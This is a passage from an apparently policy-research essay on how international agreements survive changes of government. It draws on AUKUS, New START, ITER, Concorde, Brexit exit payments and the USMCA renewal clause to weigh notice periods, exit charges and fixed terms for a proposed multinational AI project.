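The Senate clearly warned Bill Clinton about the Kyoto Protocol five months before governments finished negotiating it. In July 1997, senators voted 95–0 for a nonbinding resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The resolution opposed any climate agreement that bound rich countries to new emissions limits without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

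Clinton's negotiators accepted a target of 7% below 1990 emissions anyway, and developing countries accepted no targets. Hagel and other senators attended the Kyoto talks as observers, but this did not win their support because the negotiators did not get what the Senate had asked for. Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The other countries had accepted emissions trading largely because the United States wanted it, and then had to run it without US participation.

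Barack Obama bargained more successfully over New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons. He needed at least nine Republican votes. Jon Kyl, who led the Republicans on the issue, wanted more money to modernise American nuclear weapons, and the administration promised about $85 billion for this over ten years. The Senate approved the treaty 71–26, with 13 Republicans in favour, though Kyl voted against it.

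The promise had therefore won over enough of Kyl's party, but not Kyl himself. It was also hard to keep, since Congress gave the weapons programme less than Obama requested for 2012. The treaty itself lasted through Donald Trump's first term, though he disliked it, and expired in 2026.

### AUKUS: one day's notice

AUKUS is the nearest modern parallel to a joint AI project. Australia, Britain and the United States announced the pact in September 2021. Under the first part, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines, initially American ones and later a new model built with Britain. Under the second, the three countries develop other military technology together, including AI. Australia has committed A$368 billion over three decades, according to The Straits Times' *Australia criticises US Congressional Budget Office over AUKUS comments*.

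In May 2021 Andrew Shearer, the head of Australia's intelligence assessment agency, took the idea to the White House. MacroBusiness' *ScoMo was right to keep AUKUS secret from Labor* (2022) quotes the journalist Peter Hartcher's account of the meeting. Kurt Campbell, Joe Biden's coordinator for the region, told Hartcher that the Americans had asked whether the plan would be contentious in Australia and whether it would hold. Hartcher reports that they required both main parties' support. They left it to Scott Morrison, the conservative prime minister, to approach the opposition Labor Party.

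Morrison waited more than four months to tell Labor. Its leader, Anthony Albanese, later said in SBS's *'Broke the faith and trust'* that officials briefed him on the afternoon before the 7am announcement.

After Hartcher's report appeared in the last week of Australia's 2022 election campaign, Albanese accused Morrison of breaking faith with Washington. Morrison denied ignoring an American request and said he had not been willing to risk the agreement by telling Labor too early, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison denies AUKUS mismanagement* (2022). He had also kept the plan from many of his own ministers. Peter Dutton, the defence minister, argued that the deal would not have gone ahead if the United States had made briefing Labor a condition.

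Dutton's argument is consistent with Hartcher's account, in which the Americans required Labor's support and Morrison obtained it just in time. Morrison met the condition but gave Labor almost no opportunity to influence the plan.

The day after the briefing, Albanese set out his terms in a letter, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has since released. Labor would support nuclear-powered submarines as long as Australia acquired no nuclear weapons, kept its non-proliferation obligations and did not build a civil nuclear industry. He pointed out that the next government would probably do most of the work and proposed a bipartisan process to keep the commitment stable whoever won. In his reply, Morrison acknowledged the non-proliferation condition and offered regular briefings, but did not take up the proposal for a bipartisan process.

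### Three new governments, three reviews

Labor won the election in May 2022. At least one new cabinet minister wondered whether the government could stop AUKUS, but the idea went no further, according to a book by the journalist Andrew Fowler, quoted by AOL. In March 2023 Albanese announced the detailed plan with Biden and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister, harshly criticised it within days, according to Australian Book Review's *AUKUS in the dock* (2024). About 40 local Labor branches passed motions questioning or opposing the pact. The party has 101 branches in Western Australia alone, according to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS sparks a revolution in Labor defence policy*.

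Britain elected a Labour government in July 2024, and Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. That June, his administration announced a review of AUKUS, raising fears in London and Canberra that he would scrap the pact (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review*, 2025). In August, during the review, American lawmakers urged Trump to keep it (Zhang, *Lawmakers exhort Trump*, 2025). The Pentagon endorsed AUKUS in December, and its spokesman said the pact was consistent with Trump's "America First" agenda (TRT World, *Pentagon endorses Australia submarine pact after five-month review*).

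All three new governments had by then reviewed the pact and kept it. John Healey, the British defence secretary, thought they were right to do so, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening Remarks, AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Washington D.C* (2025). In November 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, called the American review the "best thing" for AUKUS (Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense reports AUKUS review praised, Australian Army littoral shift backed* (2026)). Both men had an interest in making the outcome look good, but a review does let a new government take responsibility for a policy it inherited. It can also frighten partners for months, as the American review did.

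Britain changed its prime minister and defence secretary again in July 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*). Labour remained in power, and in October a minister still described Britain as "all in" on AUKUS (Ministry of Defence, *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*).

### The submarines have not changed hands yet

The three countries are still changing the plan. In May 2026 they agreed that Australia would buy three used Virginia-class submarines from the US Navy. Under the 2023 plan, Australia had expected two used submarines and at least one new one (United States Studies Centre, 2026). Australia has also committed A$12 billion to a shipyard and maintenance precinct in Western Australia (Australian Submarine Agency, *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore*, 2026). The USS Colorado will be the first American submarine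 in a force that starts operating from an Australian base in 2027 (Ceder, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*, 2026).

But the United States can't easily spare the submarines. American shipyards complete about 1.1 Virginia-class boats a year, and officials once said the yards would need to build 2.3 to meet the commitment to Australia, according to HeadTopics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims* (2026). In November 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, reported that the sales could leave the US Navy with fewer attack submarines through to 2060. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, replied that the office was wrong and that production was rising.

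In 2023, Congress authorized the sale of three submarines, with the first due in 2032. Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman who supports the pact, stressed after the Pentagon review that this law remained intact (Office of Joe Courtney's *Ranking Member Courtney* (2025)). However, the law requires the president to certify before each transfer that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities. The winner of the 2028 election will have to decide whether to certify the first transfer. AUKUS has survived three changes of government, but no American president has yet had to transfer a submarine under it.

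### Did Labor's agreement save the pact?

Labor kept the promise that Albanese made in opposition, which fits the idea that prior consent helps. Early consultation can't explain this, because there was none. Labor may have stuck with AUKUS mainly because it had come to see China as a threat and did not want to look weak on defence. Australia had also cancelled its previous submarine contract, with France, so leaving the pact would have meant starting again.

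MacroBusiness argues that secrecy helped because Labor was still too eager for good relations with China in early 2021 for Morrison to trust it with the plan. This is speculation, since nobody tested whether Labor would have leaked the plan or rejected it. Morrison could also have told a few senior Labor figures in confidence. British governments brief opposition leaders privately on security matters, and American presidents tell eight congressional leaders from both parties about the most sensitive intelligence operations.

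The party or coalition that made a commitment can also reverse it. Australia's conservative coalition chose French submarines in 2016 and cancelled the contract five years later under a different prime minister.

### What an AI project could offer an opposition

The founders of an AI project would have a similar secrecy problem, especially if security services guarded it. They could brief a few opposition leaders on the classified parts and let a larger group of legislators observe the negotiations. The US Senate has had a bipartisan group following arms control talks since 1985. Observers learn which concessions other governments would never make, so they may be less likely to demand them later. But observers who dislike the result can still oppose it, as happened with Kyoto.

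Joint drafting requires more of a government because it has to accept some of the opposition's ideas. The opposition might want stricter limits on military use or a larger role for private companies, and conceding these could make the project less useful. Side payments can avoid changing the agreement. A president could offer data centres in the other party's states or money for a separate research programme. New START suggests that these payments should be delivered early, before a later Congress can reduce them.

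An opposition party sometimes gains more by refusing to agree beforehand. Voters tend to credit the government if a joint project succeeds, while a party that opposed it can benefit if it fails. Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate Republicans under Obama, told The Atlantic in 2011 that Republicans had kept their "fingerprints" off Obama's proposals because voters take a bipartisan label to mean that the two sides have settled their differences. The 47 Republican senators who wrote to Iran about the nuclear deal in 2015 saw more advantage in casting doubt on Obama's promise than in improving it.

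Parties can also change their minds after agreeing. Both major US parties supported the UN climate convention in 1992, but in 2026 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave it. In countries with many parties, the next government may be led by a party that nobody consulted. Emmanuel Macron founded his party in April 2016 and won the French presidency 13 months later.

### What American voters and parties wanted in 2026

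In a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports majorities of both parties in favour in each of the 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts it surveyed before the November midterms. The lowest Republican figure was 63%.

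A poll in May was much less encouraging. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans to act alone.

The difference probably comes largely from the questions. The Program for Public Consultation gives people information about a proposal before asking their opinion, and few object to a treaty on something that worries them. Fox News made respondents choose between cooperation and independence, which is closer to the choice they would hear in a campaign. Support for a treaty may therefore be broad but easy for a party to erode. Both questions were also about regulating AI, and someone who wants a treaty to restrain AI might well object to paying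 for a joint project to build it.

Neither party had become closely identified with AI by the midterms. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue. According to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The share was about three-quarters among Democrats and about half among Republicans. Republicans were also more likely to consider competition with China highly important.

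The two parties' administrations were further apart than their voters. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty, in September 2024. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, and that September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A US-dominated project that aimed to stay ahead of China would fit that position better than a global one. The Pentagon justified AUKUS to him in much the same way.

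## Do notice periods, minimum terms and exit charges keep members in?

A party that supported a joint project in opposition can change its mind in government. The founders can prepare for this in the agreement by requiring members to give notice before leaving, forbidding them to leave for the first few years, or charging them for leaving.

A notice period gives the departing government time to reconsider and the other members time to find new money and staff. If it is long enough, an election may take place before the exit takes effect, as happened the day before the United States first left the Paris Agreement. A minimum term protects the construction years, when members have spent a lot and have little to show for it. An exit charge compensates the members that stay, and a large one might make leaving too expensive to be worthwhile.

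A notice period can help when a government has acted in haste, but not when enough voters still want to leave. Britain had ample opportunity to reconsider leaving the European Union. Under Article 50 of the EU treaty, a member normally leaves two years after giving notice, unless all the members agree to extend the period. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions. In between, it held two general elections, and the EU's court ruled that it could cancel its notice without the other members' consent. The second election gave a large majority to Boris Johnson, who had promised to complete the exit.

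A government can also give notice without intending to leave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes how the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which covers airlines' liability, to force a change in the rules. It cancelled the notice once it got what it wanted. If members can cancel notice without penalty, the largest payer in a joint AI project could do the same before every difficult budget negotiation.

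### How easy should it be to leave?

Most agreements let their members leave. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that 70% of the agreements in her random sample had withdrawal clauses and 19% had escape clauses, which let a member suspend some obligations without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

Huikuri (2023) points out that the terms for leaving international agreements vary widely. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but one that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, must keep protecting existing investments for 20 years.

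| Agreement | When a member may give notice | Time until it is out | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | At any time | None | Whatever remains on its account |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | When it decides that its "supreme interests" are in danger | 90 days | No charge |
| European Union | At any time | Normally two years | Article 50 does not mention money |
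| Energy Charter Treaty | Five years after joining | One year | Protection of existing investments for 20 years |
| ITER | Ten years after the agreement took effect; the host never | One to two years | Its full construction share, and possibly more |

Helfer argues that easy exits can help cooperation, because a country that knows it can leave an agreement that turns out badly should be more willing to join and to promise more. But once the agreement is running, members may leave, or threaten to, whenever their promises become inconvenient. The others expect this and invest less. Negotiators therefore need exit terms strict enough to discourage opportunistic withdrawals, but not so strict that countries refuse to join, or stay and break the rules.

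The economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) suggests a drawback to easy exits. In the model, governments don't know what policies they will want later, and the possibility that one of them will leave makes it best for all of them to cooperate less from the start. But it is never best to cooperate so little that no risk of exit remains.

These arguments are compatible. Joining is safer for a country if it can leave later, but riskier if its partners can leave too. The risk from partners leaving matters more when members spend a lot of money they can't recover, so the founders of an AI project have more reason than most treaty negotiators to restrict exits.

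Helfer also counted how often countries leave treaties. Between 1945 and 2004, they ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times. From 1975 onwards, a country left a treaty about every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member. Exits are therefore uncommon but normal. The count can't show whether withdrawal clauses encourage exits, because Helfer excluded treaties without such clauses.

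Countries sometimes leave even treaties that have no withdrawal clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO in the 1950s, although neither organisation had a rule that allowed it. All four returned within a few years and agreed to be treated as if they had only paused their participation. Leaving out a withdrawal clause may do more to ease a member's return than to prevent its departure.

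### ITER's ten-year minimum

The ITER agreement has a notice period, a minimum term and exit charges (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). It barred members from giving notice for its first ten years, until October 2017. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. A departing member still owes its full share of the construction cost and, if the reactor is already running, its agreed share of the cost of dismantling it.

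The ITER agreement does not allow the host to withdraw. The host is Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, so the rule binds the EU for the agreement's initial 35 years unless all the parties agree to end it sooner. France, where the reactor stands, is not itself a party, so a French government that wanted to withdraw would have to leave Euratom. Britain did this when it left the EU. It had taken part in ITER through Euratom, so the agreement's withdrawal article never applied to it, and in 2023 it decided not to rejoin the EU's fusion programme.

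ITER's founders expected to finish construction in 2016, so the ten-year minimum term should have covered all of it. Construction was delayed, and the term ran out with much of the building still to do. A joint AI project could instead tie its minimum term to an event, such as the end of the first big training run. The term would also need a final date, so that members could leave even if the event never happened.

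ITER's exit charge is large but may be hard to collect. If a member disputes what it owes, either side can ask the chair of ITER's council to mediate, which should take no more than 90 days. After that, the dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree, so a government that didn't want to pay could refuse arbitration. Much of the debt would also be owed in equipment, and the other members can't force a factory in another country to deliver it.

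No member has yet tested these rules by leaving. The minimum term did not protect ITER's funding, since Congress cut the American contribution about two months after the agreement took effect.

### Concorde had no exit

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner. The treaty, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* (1962), committed them to share the work, costs and sales income equally. It had no break clause, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1973), and no provision for one country to carry on alone, as another minister confirmed (Hansard).

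A Labour government took office in Britain in October 1964, inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and tried to cancel several expensive prestige projects, including Concorde. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the episode, the government then discovered that the Concorde agreement was a full international treaty, not a commercial contract. Britain might therefore have to pay heavy penalties for withdrawing. Cancelling looked likely to cost more than continuing, and Britain stayed in the project.

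The treaty did not set a penalty, so ministers had to guess what France might win in court. This uncertainty may have made the treaty a stronger deterrent, because the Treasury had no fixed sum to weigh against the savings.

In April 1965 the same government did cancel the TSR-2, a British bomber with no foreign partner, which suggests that the treaty, or at least having a foreign partner, helped save Concorde. The comparison isn't perfect, because the air force could buy American aircraft instead of the TSR-2, and Britain had diplomatic reasons not to offend France, which had vetoed Britain's entry to the Common Market in 1963.

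An exit charge discourages members from leaving a bad project as much as a good one. Concorde may not have been worth saving, since its cost rose to several times the original estimate and only the British and French national airlines ever bought it.

### Germany and the Eurofighter

In 1988 Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to develop a fighter aircraft to counter Soviet ones. By 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved, reunification was costing Germany a great deal, and its new defence minister, Volker Rühe, thought the Eurofighter was too expensive. But Germany had agreed to pay a third of the development cost and would have remained liable for much of that share if it left. In December the four governments settled on a cheaper version, and Germany stayed in the project.

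The penalties were probably not the only reason Germany stayed. Studies found that lighter aircraft would save little, and the Eurofighter supported jobs in Bavaria, whose ruling party belonged to the federal coalition. Germany later cut its planned order from 250 aircraft to 180. The cost of leaving seems to have led Rühe to renegotiate rather than withdraw, which was better for his partners but still left them with a smaller programme.

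### The bill for leaving the European Union

The EU collected a large exit charge from Britain, but too late for it to deter anyone. The cost of leaving hardly featured in the 2016 referendum campaign, in which the Leave side talked mainly about the contributions Britain would save.

Once Britain had given notice, the EU refused to discuss trade until the two sides had made progress on money. Britain agreed to pay its share of the EU's budget through 2020, of spending the members had already committed to, and of staff pensions. The government estimated the total at £35–39 billion. In 2019 Johnson threatened to withhold the money, then signed an agreement that included it. Britain has been paying since.

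The United States left the World Health Organization without paying what it owed, although payment had been a condition of withdrawal for decades. Britain paid the EU because it wanted a trade agreement with its largest market, whereas the WHO had little that the Trump administration wanted. A joint AI project would have the EU's leverage if its models were good enough that a former member still needed them. In its first years, it would be more like the WHO, with little that a departing member wanted.

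### What is an exit charge worth?

Suppose a member has promised $4 billion a year for eight years, and a new government gives one year's notice at the start of the first year. It pays $4 billion during the notice period and saves the other $28 billion. An exit charge of half that saving would be $14 billion. But if the project has only a 30% chance of collecting it, the charge deters the government about as much as a $4.2 billion charge it was sure to pay. The government can still expect to save $23.8 billion.

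Suppose the government thinks the rest of its participation in the project is worth $20 billion. If it were certain to pay the $14 billion exit charge, leaving would save it only $14 billion after the charge, less than the $20 billion it would give up, so it would stay. With a 30% chance of collection, the expected saving would rise to about $24 billion, so it would leave. To keep it in, the project would need either a better than 57% chance of collecting the $14 billion or, at 30%, a charge of nearly $27 billion, and few countries would join on those terms.

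The date of the bill matters too. A government with a four-year term would save $12 billion before the next election. If the bill arrived in year six, the next government would have to deal with it.

The surest way to collect a charge is to hold the money in advance. In this example, an $8 billion deposit that the member forfeits by leaving would deter the government as much as the $27 billion charge, because nobody has to collect the deposit. A third party, such as a bank in another country, could hold the money in escrow and release it on agreed conditions. But the member would have to pay two years' contributions before the project has bought any chips, and Congress might not agree to that. A new government may also care less about losing money its predecessor paid than about paying a new bill.

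Forfeiting shares would work in a similar way. Members of Forethought's project would fund it by buying equity, and the founders could agree that any member that left would lose, say, half of its shares. The penalty would be small in the early years, when a member had paid little, and would grow with each instalment. It would also shrink if the project did badly, because the shares would be worth less, so members could leave a project that turned out like Concorde without losing much.

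Shares could also help with members that stop paying but don't leave. Some venture capital investors accept "pay-to-play" terms, under which an investor that skips a funding round loses some of its rights. A joint project could similarly reduce the shares and votes of any member that missed an instalment. Without a rule like this, a high charge for leaving might encourage governments to remain members in name but stop paying.

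Binding arbitration can also improve the chances of collection. The Energy Charter Treaty lets investors take a government to a tribunal even after its country has left the treaty. Italy left in 2016, and in 2022 a tribunal ordered it to pay an oil company about €190 million, although another panel later annulled the award. An AI project's founders could accept binding arbitration when they join, which ITER's members did not do. The winner would still have to find assets it could legally seize, and most government property is immune.

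### How would a country leave an AI agreement?

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal article, but a country that left could no longer buy frontier chips. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission, it would also lose its "good standing". It would then have no share of the profits and no access to the project's AI, and the others would shut it out of AI-related trade.

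That would be a severe penalty for New Zealand but a weak one for the United States. Members need two-thirds of the votes to decide that a country is no longer in good standing. The United States would hold 52%, so the other members could not reach two-thirds against it while it kept its votes. The draft does not specify whether a country that leaves keeps its shares or its votes.

A government with no withdrawal article to rely on might argue that circumstances had changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this, but only after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, and on other strict conditions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests the argument might apply to a treaty limiting AI if an outside country gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But anyone negotiating such a treaty today would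 foresee that risk, which weakens the argument. Helfer notes that by 2005 no country had won a court case with this argument.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted much more detailed exit terms for a treaty with the opposite purpose. It wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it believes such AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a country leave if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. That test is common in arms control and restricts governments very little, because each government decides for itself whether it has met the test.

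During the 12 months' notice, a departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or disable them permanently, under international supervision. After leaving, it would still face "protective actions" if it tried to build superintelligence. These would start with sanctions and could end with the other countries seizing or destroying its hardware.

On paper this is a far heavier exit charge than ITER's, but a country that left to build superintelligence would have good reason not to pay it. MIRI acknowledges this problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and endured the sanctions that followed. It also mentions tougher options that it left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, countries could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing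 their licences, or members could put their clusters in third countries. These options work like a deposit, because other countries would already control what the leaver stood to lose.

Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits AI. He imagines an outside country that has bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction started could respond by the time the data centre was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 agreements in an earlier study.

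MIRI wants a notice period long enough to disarm a country that is leaving, while Finke wants a short one so that members are free to react to a country that never joined. Finke's reason applies less to a joint project, because its members could respond to a rival by building faster together.

### Should a leaver keep its access?

Long notice periods carry a risk for a joint AI project, because a country that has given notice is still a member and can vote, send staff and study the newest models while it prepares to compete. If training runs kept doubling in size every six months or so, they would grow fourfold during one year's notice and up to sixteenfold during the longest wait ITER's rules allow.

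The founders could require a departing member to keep paying for the full notice period but end its access to new models and sensitive meetings on the day it gives notice. The EU did something similar with Galileo, its satellite navigation system. In 2018, while Britain was still a full member, the European Commission began excluding British companies from security-sensitive work on the system. Britain had helped to pay for Galileo and objected strongly, but it eventually gave up its plan to use the encrypted signal for defence.

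Losing access as soon as it gave notice would leave a member with less reason to change its mind, so the project should promise to restore access if the member cancels its notice. Immediate loss of access would also give a government another reason to stop paying quietly instead of announcing that it was leaving.

A government that planned its exit carefully would copy what it wanted before giving notice. The project therefore has to protect its models from current members too. Splitting up the encrypted weights would help, but it would not stop scientists from going home with what they had learned.

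The host is the hardest member to cut off, because the machines are on its territory, so ITER's founders forbade the host to leave. Forethought's proposal would put half the data centres in the United States without forbidding it to leave.

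## Should a commitment be open-ended or come up for renewal?

A government can avoid an exit charge by waiting for a fixed-term agreement to expire. Such an agreement ends on a set date unless the members renew it, whereas an open-ended one continues until somebody ends it. Most international agreements have a fixed term, according to Koremenos, even though an open-ended one seems the obvious choice for a commitment that has to outlast elections, as a joint AI project does. Koremenos thinks that governments often find a limited promise easier to keep than a permanent one.

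### Why a short promise can be easier to keep

Koremenos's theory applies when nobody knows how the members will divide the gains from cooperation. Prices, technology or bargaining power may change, and terms that suited everyone at the start may come to suit only some. In an open-ended agreement, the members that benefit from the old terms have little reason to change them, so the others may have to break the agreement or leave. If the agreement will end soon, the dissatisfied members can put up with the terms until then and ask for better ones.

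Suppose a change in the market leaves a member $3 billion a year worse off than it would be under new terms, and breaking the agreement would cost it $10 billion in lost trust and trade. The member keeps its promise if the agreement has two years left, because staying in costs $6 billion, but breaks it if 20 years remain, because staying in then costs $60 billion.

Her main example is coffee. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to keep prices up. Importing countries helped enforce the quotas, which also determined the exporters' voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted to keep the shares flexible. They settled on an agreement with an end date. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the first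 agreement to 30.8% under the last.

The United States would probably not have joined a permanent coffee cartel. It disliked fixing prices but feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin Latin American economies during the Cold War. Koremenos regards the end of the cartel as a success because it had served its purpose. Many growers would disagree, since the price of coffee fell by about half within months after the members failed to agree on new quotas and suspended the old ones in July 1989. Fixed terms had helped to keep the United States, the largest buyer, in the cartel for more than 25 years, but they also made it easy for the country to stop taking part when its reasons for doing so had weakened.

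Koremenos also tested the theory on her random sample of 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004. One set of researchers judged how uncertain the gains from each agreement were, and a different set recorded its provisions. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and negotiators tended to give these a fixed term, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about what negotiators choose but weaker evidence that fixed terms work, because it does not show that members kept their fixed-term promises more faithfully.

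The gains from a joint AI project are unusually uncertain. Nobody knows what a share in one would be worth in five years, or which member would be contributing most by then.

### Ending an agreement by doing nothing

The drawback of a fixed term is that a hostile government can let the agreement lapse, and a friendly one with a deadlocked legislature might do the same. The risk grows with the number of members that must agree. If each of the nine founders in Forethought's plan were 95% likely to renew, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance that all nine would renew once and a 40% chance that all nine would renew twice.

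The members can let a majority decide on renewal instead of giving everyone a veto. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, because several countries without nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them forever. The treaty let a majority of its members decide what would happen after that, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A single hostile government could not have ended the treaty by refusing to agree, although it could still have withdrawn.

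Renewal rules have produced very different results:

| Agreement | Renewal rule | If the members do nothing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee agreements (from 1962) | A new agreement every few years | The quotas end | Members revised the quotas three times and suspended them in 1989 |
| Intelsat's interim agreements (1964) | Members must negotiate permanent terms | The interim terms continue | Permanent terms took effect in 1973 |
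| Space station agreement (1998) | None, but governments fund the station up to a planned end date | The agreement continues without money | Governments moved the date to 2020, 2024 and then 2030 |
| New START (2011) | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | The treaty ends | The parties extended it in 2021, and it expired in 2026 |
| US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (2020) | 16 years, with a review after six | The agreement ends in 2036 | The United States declined to extend it in 2026 |

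### A treaty with 16 days to spare

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire on 5 February 2021. Russia had offered to extend it, but Donald Trump's administration wanted further concessions and left office without a deal. Joe Biden became president on 20 January, 16 days before the deadline, and the two governments completed a five-year extension on 3 February. Biden did not need another Senate vote because the treaty the Senate had approved allowed an extension. If New START had taken effect a month earlier in 2011, it would have expired while Trump was still president.

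New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. That extension preserved less than it seemed to, since Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's limits for another year after it expired, but they reached no formal agreement, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

The space station's partners have left themselves much more time to agree on extensions. Their 1998 agreement has no end date, but each government decides how long it plans to pay. The United States had expected to stop around 2016. In 2010 Barack Obama proposed continuing until at least 2020, Congress wrote that date into law the same year, and the other partners had all agreed by early 2012. In January 2014 his administration proposed extending to 2024. Congress, Russia, Canada and Japan supported this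 in 2015, and the European members followed in December 2016.

In 2018 Trump's administration proposed ending direct federal funding for the International Space Station after 2024, but Congress resisted. On the last day of 2021, Biden's administration announced an extension to 2030, which Congress passed into law in August 2022. By April 2023 Japan, Canada and the European members had agreed to keep taking part until 2030, and Russia until 2028.

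The partners usually started each extension years before the previous end date, so a reluctant government had time to change its mind or lose an election. They also had a working station to preserve, which made renewal easier to justify than it would be for an AI project in its first years.

### The trade agreement Trump signed and would not renew

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, is a more deliberate experiment with renewal. NAFTA had no end date. Trump's first administration reportedly wanted the new agreement to expire after five years unless all three countries agreed to continue, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* (2018). Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that companies would not invest under rules that might soon expire.

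The compromise is in Article 34.7 of the agreement, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023). The agreement runs for 16 years. After six years, each head of government must state in writing whether their country wants another 16-year term. If all three countries do, the new term begins and the next review follows within six years. Otherwise the three governments meet every year, and they can still extend the agreement at any time before it expires. According to the Congressional Research Service, no earlier American free trade agreement had such a clause.

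The first joint review of the USMCA took place on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico wanted to extend the agreement, but the United States refused to renew it "in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The refusal came under Trump, who had signed the agreement himself, rather than under a new party with different views on it.

The refusal did much less immediate damage than a five-year limit could have done. Under the original proposal, the USMCA would have expired on 1 July 2025 unless Trump agreed to keep it. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement instead remains fully in force until July 2036. The United States could still leave on six months' notice, but Trump would have to announce the withdrawal.

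The long window also gives later governments a chance to renew. There will be two more presidential elections before the agreement expires. If each has an even chance of producing a president who would extend it, there is a 75% chance that at least one will. If only the president in office on the final day could extend it, the chance would be 50%. Canada and Mexico would also have to remain willing, so the real odds are lower.

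Midterm elections affect renewal less, because heads of government decide whether to renew. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Janice Charette, Canada's chief trade negotiator with the United States, expects Trump's administration to keep setting the trade agenda (CityNews, *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message*, 2026).

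### Review as leverage

Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) gives the best argument for having the review. After a bitter fight to pass NAFTA, Congress mostly ignored it except when disputes arose, while politicians kept campaigning against it. By 2016 both main presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it. The lack of an end date had not protected NAFTA from a hostile president. The USMCA's regular reviews were supposed to make each generation of politicians update and defend the agreement.

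The governments followed every procedure in the first USMCA review, but the talks became tied up with tariffs, migration and drug smuggling, and less attention went to improving the agreement itself. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that the United States could use the annual reviews to demand concessions, and that the uncertainty alone may discourage investment. Schwesig and Scharf's *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026) reports that preparations for the next review had begun by October, when the US government opened a public consultation.

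Mexico has already made some concessions. It agreed to screen foreign investment in sensitive industries and improved its monitoring of steel and aluminium imports, and it hopes to sign an interim trade deal with Trump on 14 December, according to Infobae's *Sheinbaum y Trump podrían firmar un acuerdo comercial el 14 de diciembre* (2026). Nobody can say how much the refusal to renew contributed, because Mexico also wants relief from American tariffs of up to 50%.

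In a joint AI project, the member that the others can least afford to lose would gain most from this kind of pressure. Annual reviews would let the United States make new demands every year. Holding reviews every six years would limit the demands, but in AI that is long enough for the original terms to become badly outdated. The founders could reduce the pressure by limiting what comes up for renewal. Membership and payments could continue unless a member formally withdrew, while the division of votes and profits would expire and have to be renegotiated.

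### What Intelsat left for later

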